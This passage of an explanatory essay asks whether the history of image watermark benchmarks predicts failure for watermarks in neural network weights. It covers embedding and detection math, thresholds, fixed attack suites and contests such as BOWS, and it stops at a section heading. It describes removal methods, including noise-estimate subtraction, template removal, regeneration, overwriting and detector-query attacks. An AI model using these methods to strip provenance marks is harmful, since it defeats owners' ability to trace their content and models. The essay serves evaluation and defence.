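# Does the history of image watermark benchmarks predict failure for watermarks in AI model weights?

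## What a watermark test measures, in images and in model weights

A digital watermark is a hidden mark in a picture, recording or other digital file, meant to show where the file came from. Interest in watermarks grew quickly in the 1990s, when film studios and record companies feared that unlimited perfect copies would ruin their business. By 1998, Adobe Photoshop came bundled with a watermarking program (Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn, 1998, *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems*).

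A trained neural network consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the network does its task well. Anyone who obtains a copy can run it without having paid for the training. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) proposed hiding a watermark in the weights, and believed they were the first to do so. To support the claim that a mark is hard to remove, developers of such schemes have usually applied a fixed list of modifications to the marked model and then tried to read the mark again. Researchers tested image watermarks in much the same way from the late 1990s, and attackers later removed many of them with methods that were not on the lists. Whether that record predicts anything about model weights depends first on what such a test measures.

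### The parts of a test

*SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a comparison of marking schemes for image classifiers, describes every scheme as a pair of procedures. Embedding takes an object, a message and a secret key, and returns a marked object. Extraction takes an object and the key, and returns a message. The payload is the length of the message in bits. A zero-bit mark has no message and can only be present or absent. To decide whether a suspect object carries the mark, the owner extracts a message, computes the share of its bits that match the original, and declares the mark present if that share reaches a detection threshold.

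An attack counts as a removal only if the score falls below the threshold and the object keeps most of its value. Without the second condition, an attacker could remove any image's mark by replacing the image with a blank one. The value lost is called the quality loss, which is visible damage in an image and lost performance in a model. A test also needs unmarked objects, because an extraction procedure that always reported a mark would survive every attack. In Lukas and colleagues' game, the owner therefore receives either an attacked copy of the marked model or a model that never had a mark, and has to tell which it is.

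These quantities trade off against one another. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) draws them as a triangle of payload, robustness and fidelity, where fidelity is the quality that remains after embedding. A longer message leaves fewer pixels or weights to carry each bit, so each bit is easier to disturb unless the owner makes the mark stronger and accepts more damage to the image or model.

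When people talk about fingerprinting a model, they now mostly mean identifying it by comparing features it already has, without inserting anything. Petitcolas and colleagues used "fingerprint" for a serial number embedded in each customer's copy, which would now be called a watermark.

### A mark spread over an image

The best-known image scheme of the 1990s is that of Cox, Kilian and colleagues (1997), in *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia*. A US patent with almost the same title, *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia data*, goes back to an application of 1995 and sets out the steps. The owner first rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, each with a coefficient that gives its strength. The owner then picks the largest coefficients, typically 1,000 of them, leaving out the one for average brightness. The secret is a list of 1,000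 random numbers w₁, w₂, … drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and in one version of the scheme each coefficient xᵢ becomes

xᵢ′ = xᵢ(1 + αwᵢ),

with α a small number such as 0.1. Converting the altered coefficients back into pixels gives the marked image.

To read the mark, the owner compares the suspect image with the original, solves the same equation backwards and gets a list w*, which is w plus whatever noise the image has picked up on the way. The score is a correlation:

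sim(w, w*) = (w · w*) / √(w* · w*).

The change to each coefficient is too small to see, but the score adds up small matches across all 1,000 coefficients. A perfect copy of the pattern would score about √1000, or 32. If the suspect image is unrelated to w, the score behaves like a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so it exceeds 5 by chance about three times in 10 million.

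The patented method puts the mark in the largest coefficients, which represent the picture's strong, coarse patterns. A mark in the fine detail would be easy to hide, but a filter that slightly softens the picture would delete it. By the patent's reasoning, an attacker would have to add so much noise to hide a mark in the coarse patterns that the picture would be spoiled first. That reasoning doesn't cover an attack that leaves the mark's pattern intact but shifts the image underneath it. Petitcolas and colleagues reported that their program StirMark cut the score of one marked picture from 21.08 to 3.74 with slight, practically invisible stretching and bending.

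The scheme relies on informed detection, in which the owner has the unmarked original for comparison (other schemes may use the originally marked object). Besides subtracting the original, the owner can use it to undo distortion before reading the mark. The patent describes doing this by matching a few points by hand between the original and a rotated or stretched copy. A score after an attack therefore depends on both the attack and the effort the owner puts into reading the mark.

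### A mark trained into a layer

Uchida and colleagues worked with convolutional networks, which process images through banks of small filters. The layer they used for most of their experiments has 64 filters, each with 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. They averaged the 64 filters into a single list w of 576 numbers so that the result would not depend on the filters' order. Someone can shuffle a layer's filters and rearrange the next layer to match, and the network will still give exactly the same outputs.

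The secret key is a matrix X with one row for each bit of the payload and one column for each averaged weight. Its entries are again random draws from a normal distribution. Reading the mark takes one matrix multiplication, which gives the sum Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ for each bit j. The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative.

Embedding happens during training. A network learns by lowering a loss E₀, a number that measures its errors on the task. To this the owner adds a second term and trains on

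E = E₀ + λE_R, with E_R = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)].

Here bⱼ is the bit the owner wants, and yⱼ is the sum Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. The added term is large when a sum has the wrong sign and nearly zero when every bit reads correctly with some margin. The factor λ, set at 0.01, controls how strongly training favours the message. The method works because a network of this size can do the task about equally well with many sets of weights, and the added term only has to steer training to one that also encodes the message.

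The watermark did not measurably reduce the network's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the unmarked network misclassified 8.04% of the test images and the network with a 256-bit mark 7.97%. Two simpler keys, which tied each bit to a single averaged weight or to the difference between two, had slightly higher error rates (8.21% and 8.37%). They also visibly distorted the distribution of the layer's weights, which could reveal the mark. Uchida and colleagues also tried to write the message into a finished network, as one would with a picture. Weaker settings left errors in the message, and a setting strong enough to get every bit right raised the test error to 10.57%.

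Li and colleagues class this as a spread-spectrum design, and it closely resembles the image mark. Each row of X is a secret random pattern that the reader correlates with the weights, and every bit is spread across all the averaged weights. Images and weights differ more than the methods for reading their marks. An image exists before it is marked, so anyone with both versions can measure how much the mark changed it. Li and colleagues point out that weights trained from scratch with the extra term have no unmarked original. Even if they had one, it would matter little, because people don't look at weights as they do images, and the only quality that counts is how well the network performs.

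The two papers disagree a little on payload. Uchida and colleagues advise using fewer bits than there are averaged weights. Li and colleagues report reading 1,024 bits without error from the layer with 576 averaged weights, but at 2,048 bits, 28% were wrong. Their figures fit the known mathematical result that M numbers can almost always satisfy a set of random sign conditions if there are fewer than about 2M conditions. But a message near that limit leaves no slack to absorb later damage.

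A trigger-set watermark is part of a model's behaviour. The owner trains the model to give chosen answers to secret test inputs. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) does this with a backdoor, a hidden response that ordinary inputs do not set off. The owner can then check a suspect model without seeing its weights, by sending it the secret inputs and counting the chosen answers.

### What the threshold decides

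Suppose an owner has embedded a 64-bit payload with a random matrix of this kind. In a model trained independently of the matrix, each of the 64 sums is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the rows are independent, so reading the payload is like tossing 64 fair coins. On average 32 bits match, with a standard deviation of √(64 × ¼) = 4. If the owner declares the mark present at 52 or more matches, five standard deviations above the average, the probability of a false alarm is about 2.3 in 10 million. That is close to the image mark's false-alarm rate at a score of 5, for the same reason.

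Uchida and colleagues tried to read a 256-bit message from a network with no watermark and got 136 bits (53.1%) wrong. This is consistent with guessing each bit by coin toss, which would give 128 wrong bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8.

An attacker can defeat a threshold of 52 matching bits out of 64 by flipping 13 bits, even though the 51 remaining matches would be very unlikely in an unmarked model. The threshold also affects how to interpret a published result. In preliminary experiments, Uchida and colleagues had a third party embed a second 256-bit mark over the first, in the same layer but with a different key, which made 30.9% of the original bits wrong. Li and colleagues count overwriting as a weakness of the scheme, and the mark was badly damaged as a message. Yet about 177 of the 256 bits still matched, six standard deviations above chance, so an owner testing only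 for the mark's presence would have clearly detected it. The same error rate in a 64-bit payload would leave about 44 matches, too few for detection. "Removed" can therefore mean different things in two papers that report the same percentage.

The false-alarm figure holds only if the owner fixed the key and the message before seeing the suspect model. An owner who tries 1,000 keys on one model raises the chance of a false alarm to about 2.3 in 10,000, so the patent recommends a higher threshold when many watermarks are on file. Someone who can choose the matrix after seeing the model can make any list of weights yield any message by picking the sign of each row. Petitcolas and colleagues describe a related trick with images, in which a pirate subtracts his own mark from the published picture and presents the result as the original. They proposed timestamping and registering marks, which better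 embedding cannot replace.

### Robustness and security

Images shared online get compressed, cropped and resized by people who aren't trying to remove a watermark. Li and colleagues call a watermark robust if it survives this kind of processing, and secure if it also survives deliberate attempts to remove it by someone who knows at least part of the method. By their definition, an attacker can't remove a secure watermark without destroying a significant part of the object's quality.

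The usual assumption about what an attacker knows comes from cryptography. Kerckhoffs' principle, from 1883, holds that a system should stay secure when the opponent knows everything about it except the key. Petitcolas and colleagues rejected the simplest image schemes of their day on this ground alone, because these hid the message in the last bits of each pixel value, where anyone who knew the method could overwrite it. *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (2026) notes that leading recent image schemes that work without a secret key still have trivial vulnerabilities.

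A secret key is not enough to protect a watermark. An attacker who knows the secret pattern only roughly can subtract much of it, whereas most of an encryption key is usually useless to an eavesdropper. Cayre, Furon and Fontaine (2005), in *Watermarking security*, proposed measuring security by the number of marked items an attacker must observe to estimate the key, since every item marked with the same key leaks a little information about it. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) uses "security" only in this sense and leaves attacks that fool the neural network inside a modern detector to another field. That distinction is useful to a designer, but an owner whose mark is erased has lost it even if the attacker never learned the key, so the wider sense used by Li and colleagues fits the present question better.

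Attackers also differ in whether they have detector access, meaning that they can use a working detector to check whether the mark is still there. An attacker with access can make small changes until the detector no longer finds the mark, an attack that Petitcolas and colleagues were already discussing in 1998. This is a problem for anyone who wants the public to be able to check marks. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) observes that giving third parties the means to detect a watermark also gives them information that helps to remove or forge it.

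Under Kerckhoffs' principle, an opponent of the weight watermark of Uchida and colleagues knows that the owner averaged the filters of some layer and multiplied the result by a random matrix, but does not know the matrix. The overwriting experiment is an attack of this type. Its effect fell as the layer grew, from 30.9% wrong bits with 576 averaged weights to 8.6% with 1,152 and 0.4% with 2,304. Three preliminary figures are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that a watermark is harder to disturb by accident when more weights are available to hold it. They don't show how much damage an opponent could do by deliberately moving the weights as far as the task allows.

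### Fixed lists and chosen attacks

In 1997 the international federation of record companies asked for proposals for an audio watermark and listed what it had to withstand. The list, which Petitcolas and colleagues reproduce, includes two successive conversions to analogue sound and back, stretching or compression by 10%, added noise, and several kinds of filter. The federation also required that there be no other way to remove the mark without making the sound unusable. An engineer can test a scheme against these specific distortions within a week, but no amount of testing can show that it meets the last requirement, which covers every attack anyone might think of.

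A fixed attack suite is a published list of modifications, with set strengths, that the tester applies to every watermark. StirMark became the model for image suites. For networks, the usual modifications are fine-tuning (further training on new data), pruning (setting small weights to zero) and quantization (storing weights with fewer digits). Because the list is fixed, different schemes face the same attacks, other laboratories can repeat the test, and designers cannot make a new scheme look good by inventing weak attacks for it. A suite can measure robustness to ordinary processing quite well if its list resembles what people really do to images or models. Compression software does not choose its settings to damage a particular watermark, so average survival across the common settings is a meaningful measure of that robustness.

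In an adaptive attack, an opponent designs the attack knowing the watermarking method but not its secret key. Petitcolas and colleagues wrote that, given a scheme, they looked for a distortion that would make its mark unreadable without making the picture worse. Spread-spectrum marks were vulnerable to misalignment. The correlation used to detect them survives noise and changes in loudness or brightness, but it requires the secret pattern to line up with the marked object, and testing with noise alone would not have revealed this. A watermark's security against such an opponent depends on the easiest attack that works, not on the average result over a list of attacks.

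The gap also appears in the formal definition. Lukas and colleagues call a scheme robust if the message survives *any* removal attack, but the schemes they surveyed had each been tested against relatively few. Failing one of those attacks is enough to refute a claim of robustness, while passing them all supports the claim only for those attacks at the strengths tested. Extending it to other attacks or strengths requires reasons that the test does not supply. Petitcolas and colleagues seem to have recognized this when they published StirMark. They proposed that marks which failed it should count as "unacceptably easy to break", but did not propose that marks which passed should count as safe.

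### Three predictions in one question

To ask whether the image record "predicts failure" for weight watermarks is to run together three claims that need different evidence:

1. Passing a fixed attack suite is weak evidence about attacks outside the suite.
2. A later attack will remove the mark at small quality loss.
3. The mark will fail when an owner needs it.

Claim 1 concerns an inference, so it could be true even of a watermark that nobody ever manages to remove. A watermark tested against only a few attacks may still be excellent. The relevant evidence compares many schemes' results on the standard list of attacks with their results once somebody tried a different attack. The image record is most directly relevant to this claim because both fields habitually test against a list, whatever the list contains.

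Claim 2 is about the carrier and the mathematics of the mark. It requires that an attack that takes little effort exists and that someone finds it. Petitcolas and colleagues broke most of the image schemes they examined, but left open whether some scheme might resist every distortion chosen against it. For weights, the claim also depends on how much an attacker can change the numbers without harming the model, and on how much further training it would take to repair any harm. Images have no close parallel to either.

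Claim 3 depends on who is using the mark, and for what. It can be false even where a removal attack is well known, because the person who leaked a model may not have run the attack, or may not have known there was a mark to remove. Petitcolas and colleagues give the example of auditing radio broadcasts, where the mark has to survive transmission but nobody is trying to remove it. Claim 3 can also be true where nobody can remove the mark. The same three researchers defeated a web crawler that searched for marked pictures. They cut an image into tiles too small to hold a readable mark, and the browser reassembled the tiles on the page with every pixel intact. The nearest counterpart for a weight watermark is simpler. A company runs a copied model on its own servers and sends out only the answers. The mark is intact, but the owner needs the weights to read it and can't get them.

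## Image watermark benchmarks from StirMark to the present

StirMark, the usual test for image watermarks in the late 1990s, began as an attack. Petitcolas and two colleagues first attacked audio watermarks by cutting marked recordings into chunks of 500 samples and deleting or duplicating one sample in each. The change was almost inaudible, even in classical music, but a program that looked for the mark at fixed positions could no longer find it. Deleting some columns of pixels and duplicating others likewise kept SysCoP, an image watermarking program, from finding its mark. The researchers also noticed that many serious image schemes survived rotation, resizing or compression individually but not in combination, so they wrote StirMark to combine them.

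### From a minimum test to a score

In *StirMark*, Kuhn (1997) described the program's first version as an imitation of printing a picture on a good printer and scanning it back in. The program moves the picture's corners by small random amounts, by default at most about 2% of the shorter side, which stretches, shears, shifts or rotates the picture. It then recalculates the pixels and adds a small, smooth error to their values. A later version also bends the picture, most strongly at the centre, and finishes with medium-strength JPEG compression. At first the recalculation blurred the picture so much that Petitcolas and colleagues thought it was debatable whether removing a watermark this way counted, and they switched to a sharper method.

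Kuhn reported that StirMark made marks unreadable "more or less reliably" for every watermarking tool the group had found, especially when JPEG compression followed. The score for Cox and colleagues' mark fell from 21.08 to 3.74 with the settings its designers had suggested.

A mark that StirMark makes unreadable is usually still in the picture. Voloshynovskiy, Pereira and colleagues (2001), in *Attacks on Digital Watermarks*, put geometric distortions in a class of their own for this reason. A reader that could undo the distortion would find the mark again, though the search might take too much computing to be practical. (Reordering the neurons of a network has a similar effect on a weight watermark that the owner reads position by position.)

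Kuhn hoped StirMark would set a minimum requirement. Kutter and Petitcolas (1999), in *A fair benchmark for image watermarking systems*, wanted a score for comparing schemes. In their procedure, the tester embeds an 80-bit payload as strongly as possible without annoying damage (a rating of at least 4 out of 5 on a standard picture-quality scale). StirMark then produces a set of distorted copies, and the scheme earns a point for each copy that still yields the whole payload. The tester averages the points for each type of attack to get a mark out of 20, then averages those marks.

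Fixing the picture quality was an advance, because robustness figures for two schemes mean little unless both damage the picture about equally. But averaging the results could hide a serious weakness. By 2001 StirMark had nine equally weighted categories of attack, so a scheme that failed every test in one category and passed all the others would score 17.8 out of 20, although an attacker needs only one attack that works. Kutter and Petitcolas called their list a minimum. They also warned that StirMark's random distortions were still very challenging and that nobody had yet discussed a solution.

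*Evaluation of copyright marking systems* (Petitcolas and Anderson, 1999) reports tests of real products. In an early round, from August 1998, they marked five pictures with each of five products. The marks from two products, made by Digimarc and Signum Technologies, survived every filter and cropping, and survived StirMark 1.0 in 80% of cases, better than Kuhn's first impression suggested. None of the five products' marks survived StirMark 2.2, a strengthened version. Both tests used the same products and pictures, so this is a paired comparison of the kind that claim 1 calls for, though a very small one.

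The full benchmark used six pictures to test three programs: Digimarc's, Signum's SureSign and one from the University of Geneva. If a program let them set the strength of the mark, Petitcolas and Anderson made it as strong as possible while keeping the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) above 38 decibels. PSNR measures average pixel change, and 38 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 3 brightness levels out of 255. SureSign had no strength setting, so they ran it with its defaults.

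All three marks survived blurring, sharpening, conversion to 256 colours and mirror reversal in every test. When the testers rotated the pictures and cropped them to a clean rectangle, Digimarc's mark survived 95% of the tests, Geneva's 74% and SureSign's 37%. Digimarc's mark survived random geometric distortion in one of six pictures (17%), and the other two marks survived it in none.

### The designers' reply and the second generation

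Designers responded by giving the watermark reader ways to work out how the picture's geometry had changed. In one method, the owner adds the message and a template, which is a set of a few strong peaks at known places in the picture's frequency spectrum. If somebody rotates the picture by 5 degrees, the peaks also rotate by 5 degrees, so the reader can measure their new positions and turn the picture back.

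Other designers hid the message in quantities that the distortion doesn't change. Shifting a picture sideways, for example, doesn't change the strengths of its frequencies. On a suitable map of those strengths, rotation and resizing also become shifts, so measuring the frequency strengths of the map itself removes their effect too. A mark that repeats regularly also helps, because the spacing of the repeats shows how much someone has stretched the picture.

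By 2001, according to *Attacks on Digital Watermarks*, robustness to distortions of the whole picture was "more or less a solved issue". StirMark's random bending, which moves different parts of the picture by different amounts, still defeated most commercial tools, though some newer methods resisted it.

Adding a template also gave attackers a new target. A template has to stand out for the watermark reader to find it, so an attacker can find it the same way. Template removal locates the template's peaks in the image's spectrum, fills them in from the surrounding spectrum, and then distorts the image slightly. This barely damages the message, but the reader can no longer use the template to align with it. StirMark applied the same distortions to every scheme and did not include this attack.

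Voloshynovskiy, Pereira and colleagues (2001), in *Attack modelling*, built a "second generation" benchmark on this kind of knowledge. Their main idea was to estimate the watermark before attacking it. In many schemes the marked picture y is the original x plus a faint pattern w, and to anyone without the key w looks like noise. A noise-removal filter gives an estimate x̂ of the original, and subtraction gives an estimate of the mark, ŵ = y − x̂. In its simplest form, the attacked picture is then

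y − γŵ.

With γ = 1, this is the cleaned picture. A larger γ lowers quality somewhat but can reduce the correlation that the reader computes to zero. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or the embedding rule, though knowing the rule helps. Voloshynovskiy and colleagues varied the strength across the picture and made the largest changes in textured areas, where people notice them least.

They tried a version of this attack on 15 greyscale pictures, using three watermarking methods, and reported the results for one picture, Girl. None of the three detectors found a watermark in it after the attack. The picture's PSNR fell by 2.3 decibels in the worst case and rose slightly in another. Between 60% and 80% of the bits came out wrong, more than the 50% that guessing would give, so the attack had partly inverted the message. An owner who also tested for inverted messages might have detected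 the watermark.

The benchmark has six categories, each worth one point, and higher scores are better for the watermark. Voloshynovskiy and colleagues ran it on two commercial products, which they called A and B, and on an academic method, C, and averaged the results over five pictures.

| Attack | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise removal | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Noise removal, then changes opposed to the estimated mark | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
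| Noise removal, then StirMark's random bending | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying the estimated mark onto another picture | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Template removal, then a small rotation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wavelet compression | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Total out of 6 | 0.79 | 1.75 | 3.52 |

Voloshynovskiy and colleagues concluded that almost all algorithms do poorly on their benchmark, including some that do well on StirMark. The table supports the first claim much better than the second, because it does not include StirMark scores for the same three methods. The two products, A and B, are anonymous, so readers cannot look them up in Petitcolas and Anderson's tables either. A and B may have scored badly on StirMark as well.

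Product B's only full point comes from the copying test, which tests for forgery. Without that row, A scores 0.79 out of 5, B scores 0.75 and C scores 2.52, so the two products are about equally easy to strip. Method C comes from an earlier paper by three of the benchmark's four authors. Its marks were the least visible of the three by the benchmark's own measure, so heavier marking doesn't explain its higher score. But most of the attacks assume that the owner has simply added the mark to the picture, and C works differently. Voloshynovskiy and colleagues acknowledge this and note that noise removal is much harder to develop for marks like C's. C's score of 0.93 against an attack made for a different type of mark therefore doesn't measure how well it would resist one made for its own type.

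The two rows of zeros are the most convincing part of the table, because the researchers who built the benchmark had no reason to want their own method to fail. Random bending had already defeated nearly every mark in Petitcolas and Anderson's test. Template removal was new, and it worked because the attackers had read the papers describing the defence.

Several groups then tried to make testing an established practice. In *Watermarking schemes evaluation*, Petitcolas (2000) complained that attacks appeared as fast as new algorithms and argued for a public testing service. Certimark, a European project with 15 partners, started the same year and aimed to certify watermarks. The information hiding homepage's *Stirmark Benchmark 4.0* describes a complete rewrite of the benchmark that let users add their own watermarks and attacks.

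*Second generation benchmarking and application oriented evaluation* (Pereira, 2001) describes Checkmark, a program developed in Geneva from the second-generation tests. Meerwald and Pereira (2002) ran it on ten published algorithms in *Attacks, applications and evaluation of known watermarking algorithms with Checkmark*. They concentrated on attacks that don't change the image's geometry, a restriction they called artificial. These programs all still ran through a list of attacks, and outsiders couldn't try whatever attacks they liked until public contests such as BOWS.

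### Watermarks that learn the list

Neural networks have since taken over most of the design. In the arrangement that became standard after a 2018 system called HiDDeN, one network hides a message in a picture, a middle stage distorts the picture, and a second network tries to read the message. Training adjusts both networks until the second can read the message despite the distortions. The middle stage is in effect a fixed attack suite built into the training. This makes the watermark better at surviving those distortions, but a good score on a benchmark with similar distortions is then weaker evidence that the watermark would survive different ones.

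Image generators introduced a different type of watermark, which the owner adds while the picture is being made. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a picture emerges. The Tree-Ring watermark is a ring-shaped pattern in the starting noise. Gaussian Shading uses the message bits to choose the starting noise, while keeping its overall distribution normal. To read either mark, the owner runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise from the picture. Only someone who controls the generator can add these marks, so a photographer can't use them.

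Generators also gave attackers a new tool, regeneration, in which a model redraws the marked picture to show the same scene with new pixels. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent benchmark, calls WAVES (2024) the first substantial benchmark of image watermarks. It describes WAVES as having 20 attacks, covering distortions, regeneration and adversarial attacks (small changes computed to mislead a neural network). WAVES tested only three watermarks, too few to show much about types of mark.

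UnMarker, an attack from 2025, changes the strengths of a picture's frequencies instead of redrawing the picture. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026), which proposes a defence against UnMarker, explains how it works. Against marks in the fine detail, UnMarker looks for a faint change to the pixels that makes these strengths differ as much as possible from those in the marked picture. Other marks, such as StegaStamp, consist of smooth, coarse patterns. A pixel-by-pixel change to these either fails or leaves visible damage, so UnMarker adjusts a set of filters that alter neighbouring pixels together, which makes the changes smooth as well. Both steps measure the distance from the marked picture rather than a detector's response, so these calculations don't need detector access.

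The patent for Cox and colleagues' scheme argued that an attacker couldn't obscure a mark placed in the coarse patterns without spoiling the picture first. Whether UnMarker refutes this depends on how much damage it does, and two papers promoting rival attacks disagree about that. *DeMark* (2026) reports that UnMarker causes noticeable quality loss and takes up to five minutes of computing per picture. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that UnMarker changed the marked picture less than two general image models did, but also removed the mark less effectively.

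The off-the-shelf test used Tree-Ring marks and 100 text prompts. UnMarker worked much better when the attackers also cropped the picture by 10%, which lowered detection to 18%. Detection was 56% after an attack that had OpenAI's GPT-4o clean up the picture. The paper attributes the effect of cropping to the uneven way marks like Tree-Ring depend on position. Cropping has been in StirMark since the 1990s, and here, as in 1998, combining attacks achieved a result that none of them could achieve alone.

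### Thirty-two marks and thirty-four attacks

Abud and colleagues tested 32 watermarks (26 for finished images and 6 built into image generators) against 34 attacks, and no watermark withstood all of them. They took 1,000 images from each of two collections and processed more than 2.8 million images in all. Their main measure is the share of watermarked images in which the owner can still detect the watermark when the threshold allows one false alarm in 10,000.

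Most modern watermarks survive the distortions they were trained to withstand. Moderate JPEG compression, blur, brightness changes and small crops do little harm to many of them. Accuracy for older frequency-based watermarks falls close to chance under most attacks beyond mild compression.

The rotation results are more surprising. Many otherwise robust marks failed when Abud and colleagues rotated the pictures by 30 degrees. Petitcolas and Anderson had included a 30-degree rotation in their 1999 list, and Digimarc's product survived most of the rotations on that list. The tests use different thresholds and payloads, so the scores can't be compared directly, but the attack was already known in 1999. Many designers of neural marks seem to have left rotation out of training or failed to solve it. Most of the marks that did better, including DWSF, MaskWM and the older DFT-Circle, had brought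 back some form of explicit synchronization. PixelSeal became partly robust to rotation through training alone.

Regeneration did the most damage. Attacks with FLUX, a current image generator, removed nearly all marks added to finished pictures. Two of the built-in marks, Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, survived much better, which is evidence against a sweeping version of claim 2. Regeneration replaces the pixels but tends to keep the picture's composition, and enough of a mark in the starting noise can apparently survive with it to be detected.

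Whether regeneration counts as removing a watermark with little loss of quality is debatable. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) argues that a regenerated image is a different image with the same meaning rather than a damaged copy, and that the usual notion of robustness doesn't apply to it. This distinction matters a lot to a photographer, since the attacker no longer has the photograph, but not to someone spreading a fake picture of a politician, who can use the new image just as well.

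Abud and colleagues also used the 26 marks for finished pictures as attacks on all 32, adding a new mark over the old one. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) proposes this as a general removal method. In Abud and colleagues' results, marks mostly survived the addition of a different scheme's mark, and the built-in ones were almost immune. Applying the same scheme a second time, however, effectively erased most marks. The main exceptions use a secret key and survive if the second mark has a different key. The most resistant scheme was DCT CAISS, a spread-spectrum method in the tradition of Cox and colleagues. Most neural marks for finished pictures have no key, so anyone with the embedding program can write to the exact place where the owner's message is stored. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, they could have been ruled out for this use before any test.

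Some of the differences between marks come from payload length. At one false alarm in 10,000, a 30-bit mark needs 26 matching bits, so five errors defeat it. A 256-bit mark needs about 159 matches, so it can lose more than a third of its bits and still be detected. At one false alarm in 100 million, every bit of a 30-bit mark has to be right. HiDDeN, a 30-bit mark, was detected 82% of the time at a false-alarm rate of 10%, but only 1% of the time at that strictest setting. More bits don't help indefinitely, since ChunkySeal, with 1,024 bits, was no more robust than marks with a quarter as many.

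Image quality also affects the ranking. StegaStamp was the most robust overall of the marks added to finished pictures, but it changes the picture far more than its competitors do. InvisMark was the least visible of the marks that balanced robustness and quality well. Attacks written specifically to remove watermarks did the most damage to the mark for a given visible change. Rotation and cropping are hard to compare this way, because pixel-by-pixel measures rate a slightly rotated picture as badly damaged. In 2001, *Attacks on Digital Watermarks* made the same objection to StirMark's use of PSNR.

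*WARP* is also a fixed attack suite, though a broad one, so a mark that held up in it has only been shown to resist those 34 attacks. Gaussian Shading held up in *WARP*. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) also found that it resists removal, but reports that it fails against spoofing, in which an attacker makes a picture falsely appear to carry the owner's mark. Stable Signature, another built-in mark, resisted spoofing but not removal. The paper proposes a competing scheme, so its comparison isn't neutral, but the copying test of 2001 had already separated removal from forgery.

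### A watermark in mass use

Google's SynthID-Image is a neural watermark added to finished images, and by October 2025 Google had put it on more than ten billion images and video frames. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) separate robustness from security much as Li and colleagues do, but they also count forgery as a security threat. To test robustness, they chose and tuned a large set of everyday image changes by hand. They write that perfect security is impossible, so they concentrated on making the most important attacks difficult and expensive.

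Gowal and colleagues report that SynthID-O, a version for outside partners, had the least visible marks of the systems they compared and, at one false alarm in 1,000, the best average detection after ordinary transformations. This is the developer's own result, and it doesn't measure what a determined attacker could do. Protection against such an attacker depends partly on restricting access to the tools. Gowal and colleagues mention limiting how often anyone can query the detector and giving the embedding program only to trusted customers, and in 2025 only trusted testers could use the verification service.

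*WARP* doesn't include SynthID. Abud and colleagues used the designers' published code and trained networks, or wrote their own versions of older schemes from the original papers.

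## Public contests to remove image watermarks

In a public contest, the organisers publish watermarked files and let anyone attack them by any method, rather than running a fixed list of attacks. They usually provide a way to check whether the watermark is gone. Many people then look for the weakest point of one scheme, and they can change tactics after each failure.

In an early contest in September 2000, the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), an industry group, offered up to $10,000 to anyone who could defeat its candidate technologies, which included four audio watermarks. For each watermark, entrants got one song with and without the mark, plus a second marked song to clean. Researchers from Princeton, Rice and Xerox submitted clips that SDMI's online checker accepted as clean for all four watermarks, although SDMI disputed their success. The researchers could study each mark by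 subtracting the unmarked version of a song from the marked one, but a pirate may not have both versions.

### The first BOWS contest

The best-documented image contest is BOWS (Break Our Watermarking System), which ECRYPT, a European network of cryptology researchers, opened on 15 December 2005. The contest's organisers, Piva and Barni, wrote in *Design and Analysis of the First BOWS Contest* (2007) that they wanted to learn how and when attackers could break an image watermark while keeping the picture quality as high as possible.

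The contest website offered three watermarked greyscale images of 512 × 512 pixels. Entrants uploaded altered versions and learned whether the detector still found the watermark. The organisers kept the watermarking method secret for three months. They then revealed that it was a published scheme by Miller, Doërr and Cox, and left the contest open for another three months without a prize.

To qualify, an entrant had to remove the mark from all three pictures and keep each one's PSNR above 30 decibels, measured against the marked version. The highest average won. For pixels with values from 0 to 255,

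PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the average squared change per pixel. Every 20 decibels divides the typical change by ten. It is about 25 brightness levels at 20 decibels, 2.5 at 40 and a quarter of a level at 60, which is possible because most pixels then don't change at all.

In *Lessons from the BOWS Contest*, Westfeld (2006) first tried standard distortions. Removing the mark with noise lowered the PSNR to between 17 and 20 decibels and badly degraded the pictures. Dimming was even less effective. With the brightness cut to about 1%, only four nearly black shades remained, but the detector still found the mark. It also found the mark in a version of the strawberry image with only three shades. A detector that picks the best match among many patterns gives the same answer if all the matches shrink by the same factor, which helps explain why the mark survived dimming.

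Rotating each picture by 0.2 to 0.5 degrees removed the mark, but the rotated pictures had a PSNR of only 23 to 29 decibels, so the rules disqualified them. Westfeld shows how misleading PSNR can be. Shifting the picture of the woodland path sideways by one pixel is hardly visible but gives 19.84 decibels, while a version with obvious damage in the sky scores 30.83. StirMark's small rotations would probably have defeated the BOWS mark on the first day, so BOWS is not an example of a mark that passed a good fixed attack suite and was then removed by a new attack.

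Nobody qualified in the first six weeks. The organisers initially limited each internet address to 40 queries a day, then raised the limit to 5,000 in January. Entrants therefore began to get much more feedback at about the time of the first successes, though they had also had longer to work on the problem.

### How the winners found the hidden design

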